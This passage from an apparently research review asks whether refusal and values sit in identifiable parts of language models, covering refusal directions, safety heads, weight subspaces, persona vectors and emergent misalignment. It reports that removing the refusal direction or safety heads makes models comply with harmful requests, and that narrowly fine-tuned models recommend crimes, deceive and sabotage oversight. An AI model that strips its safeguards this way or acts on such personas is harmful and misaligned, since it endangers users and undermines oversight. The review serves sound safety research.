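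Values are even less likely to have their own expert, because they have no characteristic vocabulary, subject or format. A model summarising a company's performance is processing business prose whether or not it mentions a bad quarter, so its router will probably select much the same experts for an honest summary as for a misleading one.

Developers can get experts with clearer roles if they don't leave the router to divide the work. EMO was trained to be modular. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method in *DEMIX Layers*. They divided their training text into eight domains by source, such as court opinions, medical papers and product reviews, and gave each domain one expert in every layer. During training, every token in a document went to the expert for its source, so there was no router to balance. Developers could then add an expert for a new domain, or remove one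 to restrict what the model could draw on, without retraining the rest.

The smallest version with experts predicted text better than a dense model with the same training budget, and the largest did at least as well. The attention layers remained shared, so removing an expert did not necessarily remove everything the model had learned from its domain. The method also depends on labels, which Gururangan and colleagues had because they knew each document's source. A developer could similarly label harmful requests and train an expert on them. Labelling the text that involves a model's values would be much harder, because nearly any text can involve them.

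## Where in a network is refusal computed?

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than most safety behaviours, partly because refusals often contain stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", that make them easy to recognise. Different studies have traced refusal to a single direction, to small sets of weights and neurons, and to a few attention heads. Most of these findings concern localization, specificity and causal role. Some also concern encapsulation, because they show what information affects whether the model refuses.

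### One direction in thirteen models

The best-known result comes from the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found a direction along which internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. The direction passed both halves of the causal role test, because removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

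The direction also did fairly well on specificity. In the largest model of each of the five families, removing it changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss, so the direction may affect more than refusal.

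The researchers named the direction after its effect and did not claim to know what it represents. They said it might represent "harm" or "danger", but later experiments that separated refusal from the recognition of harm make this less likely.

### Searches for the physical parts

A direction is a pattern of activity, so finding one does not identify the neurons or attention heads that produce it. In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues reported that removing certain neurons, or certain components of the weight matrices, damaged safety behaviour but preserved the model's general usefulness. Another team selected, in every layer, neurons that affected refusal, but it was unclear how removing them affected the model's other abilities.

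In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) described a group of attention heads as a "safety module". They represented each concept as a vector and selected the heads whose outputs aligned most closely with it. Three to ten heads were enough for each concept, and changing their influence affected only about 0.1% of a model's weights. Interfering with the safety heads made models comply with harmful requests much more often.

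The result supports localization and the removal half of causal role, but the selection method provides little evidence of specificity. It scores a head by what it writes and ignores what it reads or what else it does. In one harmless example, Su and colleagues found five heads for "San Francisco" in a small Gemma model and reversed their contribution. Asked for five cities in California, the model then included New York City, London and Chicago. The heads evidently affected knowledge of California as well as one city's name. The team suspects that the vector they started from mixed several meanings.

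Their "French" heads were all in the later layers. Reversing these heads' contribution made the model switch to English, cutting the share of French questions it answered in French from 85% to under 2%. Earlier research suggests that such models work out an answer in English and translate it near the end, so the French heads may only do the translation. A safety module found by the same method might produce the refusal without making the judgement behind it.

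Different methods also place refusal in different parts of the network. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that contribute to a direction shared by refusals prompted by harm and refusals prompted by missing knowledge. The highest-scoring heads were in the last fifth of the layers in a Llama model and a Qwen model, but between 12% and 60% of the way through a Gemma model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) estimated which feed-forward channels matter for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and found most of them in the first few layers and the last layer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined heads that attend to an empty reasoning section when a request is harmful, and found the most influential heads in the lower layers.

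These results are compatible, because the studies measured different things. Early layers may help the model recognise what a request involves, while the last layers commit the model to a reply. In models that reason before they answer, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small fraction of attention heads whose activity is associated with fewer refusals. If refusal depends on parts at both ends of the network, and other parts reduce it, a small group of heads is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

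### What safety training does to the weights

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training changes a model's weights along a few distinctive directions. If it did, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning. Such directions differ from the refusal direction, which describes the model's activity while it runs.

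Their projection test has five steps.

1. Subtract the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained model. The difference is the change that the training made.
2. Rank the directions in that change by size, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and keep the largest ones. Together they form a candidate "safety subspace".
3. Fine-tune the safety-trained model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Each run produces a new change, Δ.
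4. Split each change into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it: Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ, where P is the projection onto the subspace.
5. Add only one of those parts to the safety-trained model, then measure its maths accuracy and the harmfulness of its answers. Another language model scores harmfulness from 1 to 5.

If the change Δ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the horizontal axis, the part of Δ inside the subspace is (3, 0). A vector's energy is the sum of its squared entries, so this part has 9/25, or 36%, of Δ's energy.

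Ponkshe and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no evidence that the subspace is specific to safety. If it were, harmful training should have put a larger share of its energy there than maths training did, but the shares were about the same. Keeping only the part inside the subspace should also have preserved the harmful effect while losing most of the improvement in maths, and this did not happen either. Changes along the top directions had more effect than changes of equal energy along random ones, but they improved maths as well as increasing harm. The directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour.

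In another experiment, the training data was 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. The table gives the maths accuracy and harmfulness score of three Qwen-2.5 models. The middle columns give the results of keeping only the part of the change that lay in the top half of the safety-training directions, or in a random subspace of the same size.

| Model | Before mixed training | Safety-training directions | Random directions | Whole change |
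|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
| 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

In the smallest model, the safety-training directions carried more of both the increase in harmfulness and the improvement in maths than the random directions did. In the largest, they carried more of the harm but no more of the improvement in maths, so the two effects are less symmetrical than the paper's conclusion suggests. The differences are small, though, and in all three models the safety-training directions carried less than half of the increase in harmfulness, so they are far from being a subspace that developers could lock to keep a model safe.

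The researchers also tried to clean the mixed change by deleting the part inside the subspace. This reduced harmfulness and maths accuracy together, and it reduced maths accuracy faster than deleting random directions did.

A safety subspace might still exist elsewhere in the weights. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of the weight changes produced by different kinds of training. Safety training and harmful training have opposite effects on a model's safety, so a safety subspace should appear as an overlap between their directions. But the largest overlap was between the maths training and the harmful training. In models that had received only safety tuning, without the rest of the usual alignment training, the largest overlap was between the maths training and the safety training.

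Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, show that developers can reduce some of this entanglement. They use small samples of general tasks to estimate which directions of change would affect a model's existing abilities. They then remove those directions from each safety update, replacing the update g with g − U(Uᵀg), where the columns of U are the protected directions. With two stages of safety training, the average gain across safety and ability tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The method reduces interference between safety and other abilities, but it does not confine safety to a separate module, because it protects at most one direction per sample of tasks and safety training can still change the network in every other direction.

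### A variable with many writers

In the 2024 result, a single direction controls refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate place for safety. These results are compatible if the refusal direction is a variable, meaning a quantity that many parts of the network change and many others use. A company's bank balance is a variable in this sense. It is one number, and freezing it would stop the company's spending, but sales, payroll and tax all affect it, and no single department produces it.

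The residual stream makes this easy to write down. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the strength of the refusal signal along a direction r is also a sum:

r · (final vector) = r · (starting vector) + Σ r · (attention outputs) + Σ r · (feed-forward outputs)

Suppose 20 blocks each add 0.5 to the signal along one direction, for a total of 10, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 6. Removing one block leaves 9.5, and removing seven leaves 6.5, so the model still refuses. Setting the total to zero stops every refusal because it cancels all 20 contributions. Refusal would therefore seem to be in one place if researchers tested the direction, but nowhere if they removed blocks one at a time.

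Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, searched four open models for a small set of attention and feed-forward blocks whose contributions could account for the effect of the whole refusal direction. Sets of 10 to 13 blocks, or 28% to 48% of those before the layer they studied, accounted for 88% to 101% of the effect. (A figure above 100% means that intervening on the blocks had slightly more effect than the usual intervention on the residual stream.) The attention blocks contributed most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The feed-forward contributions were more spread out, and some opposed refusal.

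Siu and colleagues conclude that the model computes refusal through a structured mechanism rather than spreading it evenly through the network. That seems right, but a third of the blocks is a large share for a module, and each block contains many heads or thousands of neurons that also do other work. The blocks' largest outputs were also not concentrated in the coordinates that make up most of the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that the direction's pattern emerges only when the blocks' contributions are added together.

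Reblitz-Richardson reports that refusal is even more widely distributed in OLMo-3. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of what the whole network wrote at the point of decision. None of the top ten heads simply copied a signal that the request was harmful.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that individual experts carry much but not all of the refusal signal. They also found that how often the router selects an expert on harmful requests poorly predicts whether that expert carries the signal.

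If refusal is a shared variable, intervening on it in different places should have similar effects. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which tries to strengthen refusal against attacks, reports that adding the same direction to either the attention output or the residual stream lowered the attack success rate by statistically indistinguishable amounts. Being able to change refusal at one place in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes it there.

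This account also explains how safety training can produce a single refusal direction without a separate set of refusal weights. Many blocks can learn to write to the same direction, using weights that also support maths and everything else the model does.

Ponkshe and colleagues report finding no distinct safety subspace in the models' activity either, which is harder to reconcile with the refusal direction. Their test may have missed that direction because it compared the directions along which activity was strongest, and Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 carries very little of the activity's variation. They also recorded activity at the last token of the model's answer, whereas the 2024 study used activity from just before the answer begins. Their result is good evidence that the models use largely the same representations for harmful and harmless requests,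 but weak evidence against a narrow signal that controls refusal.

### What refusal depends on

A refusal mechanism could be encapsulated even if many components contribute to it. Reblitz-Richardson tested what information OLMo-3 uses for refusal, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. He copied internal activity from one request in each pair into the other and measured how much this changed the model's refusal signal and its moral judgement. He then copied only the part of that activity that lay along directions associated with moral content, and increased the number of directions in steps.

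| Moral directions copied | Share of full effect on refusal | Share of full effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Moral judgement kept changing as the researcher copied more moral content, while refusal levelled off at about the effect a single harm direction could produce. Around three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. The comparison is not conclusive, because the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap included zero, but refusal levelled off in the same way in both of the smaller batches that made up the 42 pairs.

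In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, so the model seems to use much the same moral information for both. Removing the refusal direction also cut the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, the same kind of removal barely affected moral judgement. An auditor therefore can't assume that refusal mechanisms in two models of similar size use the same information, or that removing them has the same side effects.

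Even the narrower mechanism gets its harm signal from earlier layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision to refuse also depends on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that portrayed a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases he tried.

The refusal direction also seems to come mostly from safety training. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions before and after this training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The moral directions in OLMo-3 had a similarity of 0.76, so training had rotated them but left them recognisable. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. This may be why refusal is so easy to separate from moral judgement in OLMo-3, although safety training didn't separate the two as cleanly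 in Llama.

Some jailbreaks work because a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties together the model's internal directions for harm and refusal, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. If this result holds, safety depends on the connection between the two representations as well as on the representations themselves, and inspecting only one of them would not reveal that connection.

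### More than one kind of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information and tasks the model has no means of doing. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

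Yet pushing the model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for the missing information.

A simple model shows how different directions can act as one knob. Let c be a shared refusal component, and let s₁ and s₂ be components specific to two kinds of refusal. All three have length 1 and are at right angles. Now define

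d₁ = (c + s₁)/√2 and d₂ = (c + s₂)/√2

The cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂ is 1/2, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Pushing the model's activity by α along either direction moves it by α/√2, or about 0.71α, along c. If c determines whether the model refuses, both pushes will work equally well, while s₁ and s₂ affect the wording. The researchers found this kind of structure when they broke the directions into finer features, with many kinds of refusal sharing a core set of features and each also having its own.

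Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. Non-safety refusals must therefore depend partly on something other than the shared core. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly.

Safety refusals may not have a unique direction either. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal depends on "cones" of directions. A cone contains every positively weighted combination of a few basic directions, so it holds infinitely many directions, all of which can control refusal. An auditor who monitored only one direction might therefore miss a change in another that had the same effect on refusal.

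### Why a successful edit does not reveal a location

Much of the evidence above comes from changing part of a network and checking whether its behaviour changes. Research on behaviours other than refusal shows how this method can mislead.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact in a language model work best at the layers where the fact is located. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, such as that Paris is in France, they scrambled the model's representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer predicted "France", then restored the original activity a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brought the answer back, those layers apparently carried the fact. They then tried replacing the fact with a false one by editing weights at various layers, and compared the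 results.

The location of a fact barely helped predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, the default for editing this model, the two measures had a slight negative correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last. One plausible explanation is that information about a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit at any of them can override it.

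Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthful behaviour, and simple edits to those heads worked much better than the same edits to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random sets of 16 often worked as well as the chosen ones. They then edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits each made the model about as truthful as did much broader fine-tuning, and none of the five heads had stood out in the original search.

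An optimised edit can give a head a function it never had, so it shows that the head can control a behaviour but not that it normally does. This objection applies most directly to the activation half of the causal role test. Ablation is less open to it because removing a part adds nothing new, although the removed part may be necessary for the behaviour without computing it.

Ablation can also err in the opposite direction when other parts compensate for the one removed, and Siu and colleagues warn that this can happen with refusal. They therefore looked for sets of blocks that work together, and also tested the blocks they had left out. Intervening on the leftover blocks had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-Mini, with scores of 1.6% and 3.3%. The scores were 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so in those two models the main set left out some blocks that affect refusal.

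## Are a model's values stored in one place?

Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusals with almost no change to its moral judgements, so the part that controls refusal need not contain a model's values. Values might still have their own module, but only if a system's values can be separated from its beliefs, because a module that also held its knowledge of the world would be most of the system.

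### Wants and beliefs

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that desires and beliefs are separate, and that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Two diners can agree about everything on the menu and still order different meals. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A desire is like the shopper's list, because the shopper should change what is in the trolley if it doesn't match, whereas a belief is like the detective's list, which the detective should correct to match the trolley.

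Decision theory writes the separation into a formula:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × desirability of that outcome)

In decision theory, probabilities represent beliefs and desirabilities represent wants. A program that stored them in separate tables would have a values module, and its owner could replace the desirabilities without changing the probabilities.

A neural network can behave well without storing probabilities and values in separate tables, because its choices depend on their products. Suppose one person thinks rain is 20% likely and rates getting soaked as a loss of 10, while another thinks rain is 50% likely and rates it as a loss of 4. Both expect to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so both will take it if they rate carrying it as a loss of 1. A network could store just the expected loss of 2, without the probability or the value used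 to calculate it. But the two people will act differently in some other situations. If rain is certain and both rate carrying the umbrella as a loss of 5, only the first person will take it. Training on varied situations therefore favours storing probabilities and values separately, but doesn't guarantee it.

A separate desire would also depend on the rest of the system. To act on "avoid harm", a cook has to know that satay contains peanuts and that one of the guests is allergic to them. A follower of Hume can reply that this knowledge is all belief, and that the desire merely points to the concept of harm. The desire is then still separate, but it has very little content. An auditor who found it would learn only that the system avoids whatever its other parts classify as harmful, so the desire would pass the localization test but fail the test of separate auditability.

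### One goal or many influences

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) bases a proposal on the idea that an AI's goal can be replaced. It assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given, and that the AI's internal concepts roughly match human ones. With good enough tools for reading the network, developers would take three steps.

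1. Find the AI's internal concept for the thing they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". Developers would set the network's goal directly, which would remove the risk that training gives it a different goal from the one they intended. They would still have to choose a good goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He expects developers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". *The pointer resolution problem* adds that the relevant concept might exist in the network but be very fuzzy.

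Readers of the post objected that efficient search depends on shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with specialised rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to maximising its number of pawns, neither those rules nor its table of solved endgames would help. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is useful for finding a path between any two points.

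*Searching for Goals* tested the idea on a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The researchers could partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes, but they found no long-range planning that they could retarget. A small agent may be too weak to develop a general search process, so we can infer little about larger systems from this result.

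Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a very different picture, called shard theory, in the same year. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, they regard human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. When a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, and those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. If values form this way, changing a person's values would require finding and adjusting many shards, each of which matters only in some contexts, because there is no single goal to replace.

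If a network has a single goal, training that rewards bad conduct in one narrow area could change that goal, and therefore the network's conduct everywhere. If it has many shards, the effect should be strongest in situations that resemble the training and weaker elsewhere.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in some cases praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

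The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The models had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

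Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and wrong answers on every subject produced broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Training on correct answers didn't have this effect.

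The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Since this version had no safety-trained part to lose, the result is evidence against the simplest modular explanation, in which safety training installs a safety part and the bad data disables it.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice. Their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but showed no strong change on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

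The same study shows how easily these experiments can mislead. A misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. They also failed to reproduce the clean link that earlier work had reported between behaviour and a sudden turn in the model's weights.

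### Features and directions for personas

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the bad training had changed inside GPT-4o. It split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, which they ranked by how much each feature's activity rose after the training. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the model's activity, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was active on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

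One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A careless or malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens the model's imitation of that character, including its other habits.

Anthropic's persona vectors are a simpler way to find such directions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), and then to show the opposite. They average the model's internal activity over each set of replies and subtract one average from the other:

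persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a trait's vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In OLMo-3-7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Those early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the later ones. The directions therefore existed before safety training, which seems to have changed how strongly the model expresses traits it could already portray.

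Models trained on different kinds of bad advice often change in similar ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the misalignment directions in such models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared attention heads. They made three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ranked 368 heads in each by how much they pushed activity along that version's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions. Random top-five lists would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

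They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence for localization and for one half of causal role, that removing the heads reduces misalignment, though it comes from only nine questions. In the medical version, more than half of the misalignment remained after the removal. Haseeb and Tahir say they haven't shown that the heads are the complete mechanism or that the heads do nothing else. Scores on a maths test barely changed, but 30 questions is a very small check of specificity.

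Nadaf has the strongest causal evidence. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. Before training the model on bad advice, he used the differences in its activity to find a small "persona subspace". Blocking that subspace throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

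This was much harder to remove after training, even though it looks like the module a developer would want to find. Blocking the subspace in an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried editing the subspace out of the weights. When he injected the persona into the edited model, the misalignment returned at the same dose as before, and about 97% of the persona direction had re-formed inside the space he had cleared. The persona can evidently shape what a model learns without being the only way the model later expresses it.

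Nadaf tested one model and didn't reproduce every part of the original result. His versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the educational framing gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley's team found.

### One direction or several

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a single misalignment direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28%.

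Some of this disagreement may come from the method. A direction computed as a difference between averages also captures style, and a model trained on code may give misaligned answers that look unlike medical advice. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on code. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who removed one misaligned model's direction from another could make the second model worse.

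Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads more to questions that closely resemble the training data. They measured the distance between each question and the training data in the original model's internal activity, before any bad training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they changed the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, but kept its content. When the researchers simply told models to be evil, distance had no consistent effect.

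The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The pattern still fits shard theory better than the idea that a single goal was replaced, because the change fades as situations become less familiar.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found several separate influences. They repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models, where bad fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Of 126 features they picked as likely causes, 25 could cause misalignment when added alone. One feature in Gemma 3 raised the misalignment rate to 62%. In Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of world domination, another produced rigid rules about how men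 and women should behave, and a third produced calls for mass mobilisation.

The features that were best at causing misalignment weren't always good at reversing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest one failed to repair the misaligned models across subjects, so these features met only half of the test for a causal role. Strengthening quite different features sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment after bad medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

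Broad misalignment may not require a representation of values. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models to give bad answers in one of five artificial domains and measured the spread to the others. Misalignment spread more for tasks that the model had learned well, possibly because the model uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so damaging it in one domain damages it in the rest. In that case, training would have damaged a shared skill, and the apparent change in values would be a side effect.

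### Neurons for human values

Other researchers start from a list of human values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz grouped basic values under four broad orientations, including self-enhancement and openness to change. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) searched four models for neurons associated with these orientations. Fewer than 0.4% of the neurons qualified, and the models' scores for a chosen value rose as more of those neurons were edited.

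In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% would be about 1,800 neurons, spread over many layers. The orientations also overlap. Enjoying life, for example, belongs to both self-enhancement and openness to change, so an edit that strengthens one orientation is likely to affect the other. The localization is therefore weak, and the overlap is evidence against the neurons being specific to any single value.

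It is also unclear whether such neurons carry values or only the language people use to discuss them. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares neurons involved in the values a model expresses by default with those involved when a prompt tells it what to value. One neuron involved in both cases responds to sentences beginning with "This" or "I", and another responds to phrases such as "more importantly". A neuron specific to prompted values responds to descriptions of charity and community support. Strengthening that neuron could easily make a model write more about helping people without making it more helpful.

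To find out whether neurons carry a value or only the vocabulary associated with it, researchers would have to edit the neurons and then give the model tasks that never mention the value. If the neurons carry honesty, for example, strengthening them should make the model more likely to include a bad quarter in a summary for investors. An edit that only made the model use the word "transparent" more often would have changed its vocabulary.

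The persona experiments go further, since the models recommend different actions as well as using different words. But most of them score a model's written answers to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Vetter and colleagues note that their most misaligned version of Gemma 3 sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical, which sounds more like playing a role than pursuing a goal. A model can also behave worse while its answers to such questions show no misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but on other tests it deceived more and was more likely to sabotage oversight.

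### Specificity and encapsulation

The simplest reading of these results is that many models have one or more shared variables that represent the kind of character they are portraying, and that narrow training can shift these variables. Like the refusal direction, such a variable can control behaviour across many subjects without being a module.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the representations behind a model's values are not specific to those values. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had early versions of OLMo-3 continue stories about a character called Alex, and extracted vectors that also changed how the finished assistant behaved. The model apparently uses overlapping representations for villains in fiction and for its own conduct. Nadaf found a drawback of this overlap when he prevented training from changing a related set of directions in the weights. The model became less prone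 to misalignment, but also worse at portraying a competent bad character on request, with its score falling from 9.31 to 3.50 on his scale. When he applied the same restriction to random directions, the score was 9.56.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, directly tested how specific persona vectors are. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination (making up facts). During fine-tuning, they added the hallucination vector to the models' activations so that training would not need to change the weights to produce the trait. They removed the vector afterwards. The table compares models trained with and without the vector.

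| Model | Harmful requests answered, untreated | Harmful requests answered, treated | Hallucination score, treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The untreated models' hallucination scores were 89% or higher, so the vector changed refusal far more than the trait it was named after. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect. Each figure comes from a single training run. The hallucination data itself seems to have damaged refusal, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage.

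A behaviour can also respond to several directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy by using vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. In a Gemma model, the best of these worked 68% as well as a vector made specifically for sycophancy, and in a Qwen model, 98% as well. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector. They may all act on the same mechanism later in the network, but, as with refusal, monitoring a single direction would not be enough.

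Encapsulation looks even less likely. To judge where a piece of flawed code falls between careless and helpful, a model has to consider who asked for it and why, and almost any information could bear on that. Irrelevant information also affects models' answers. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions and scored the misaligned models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average scores for different versions of the same question were spread over 51 to 74 points, depending on the model.

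## Can training confine a capability to chosen parameters?

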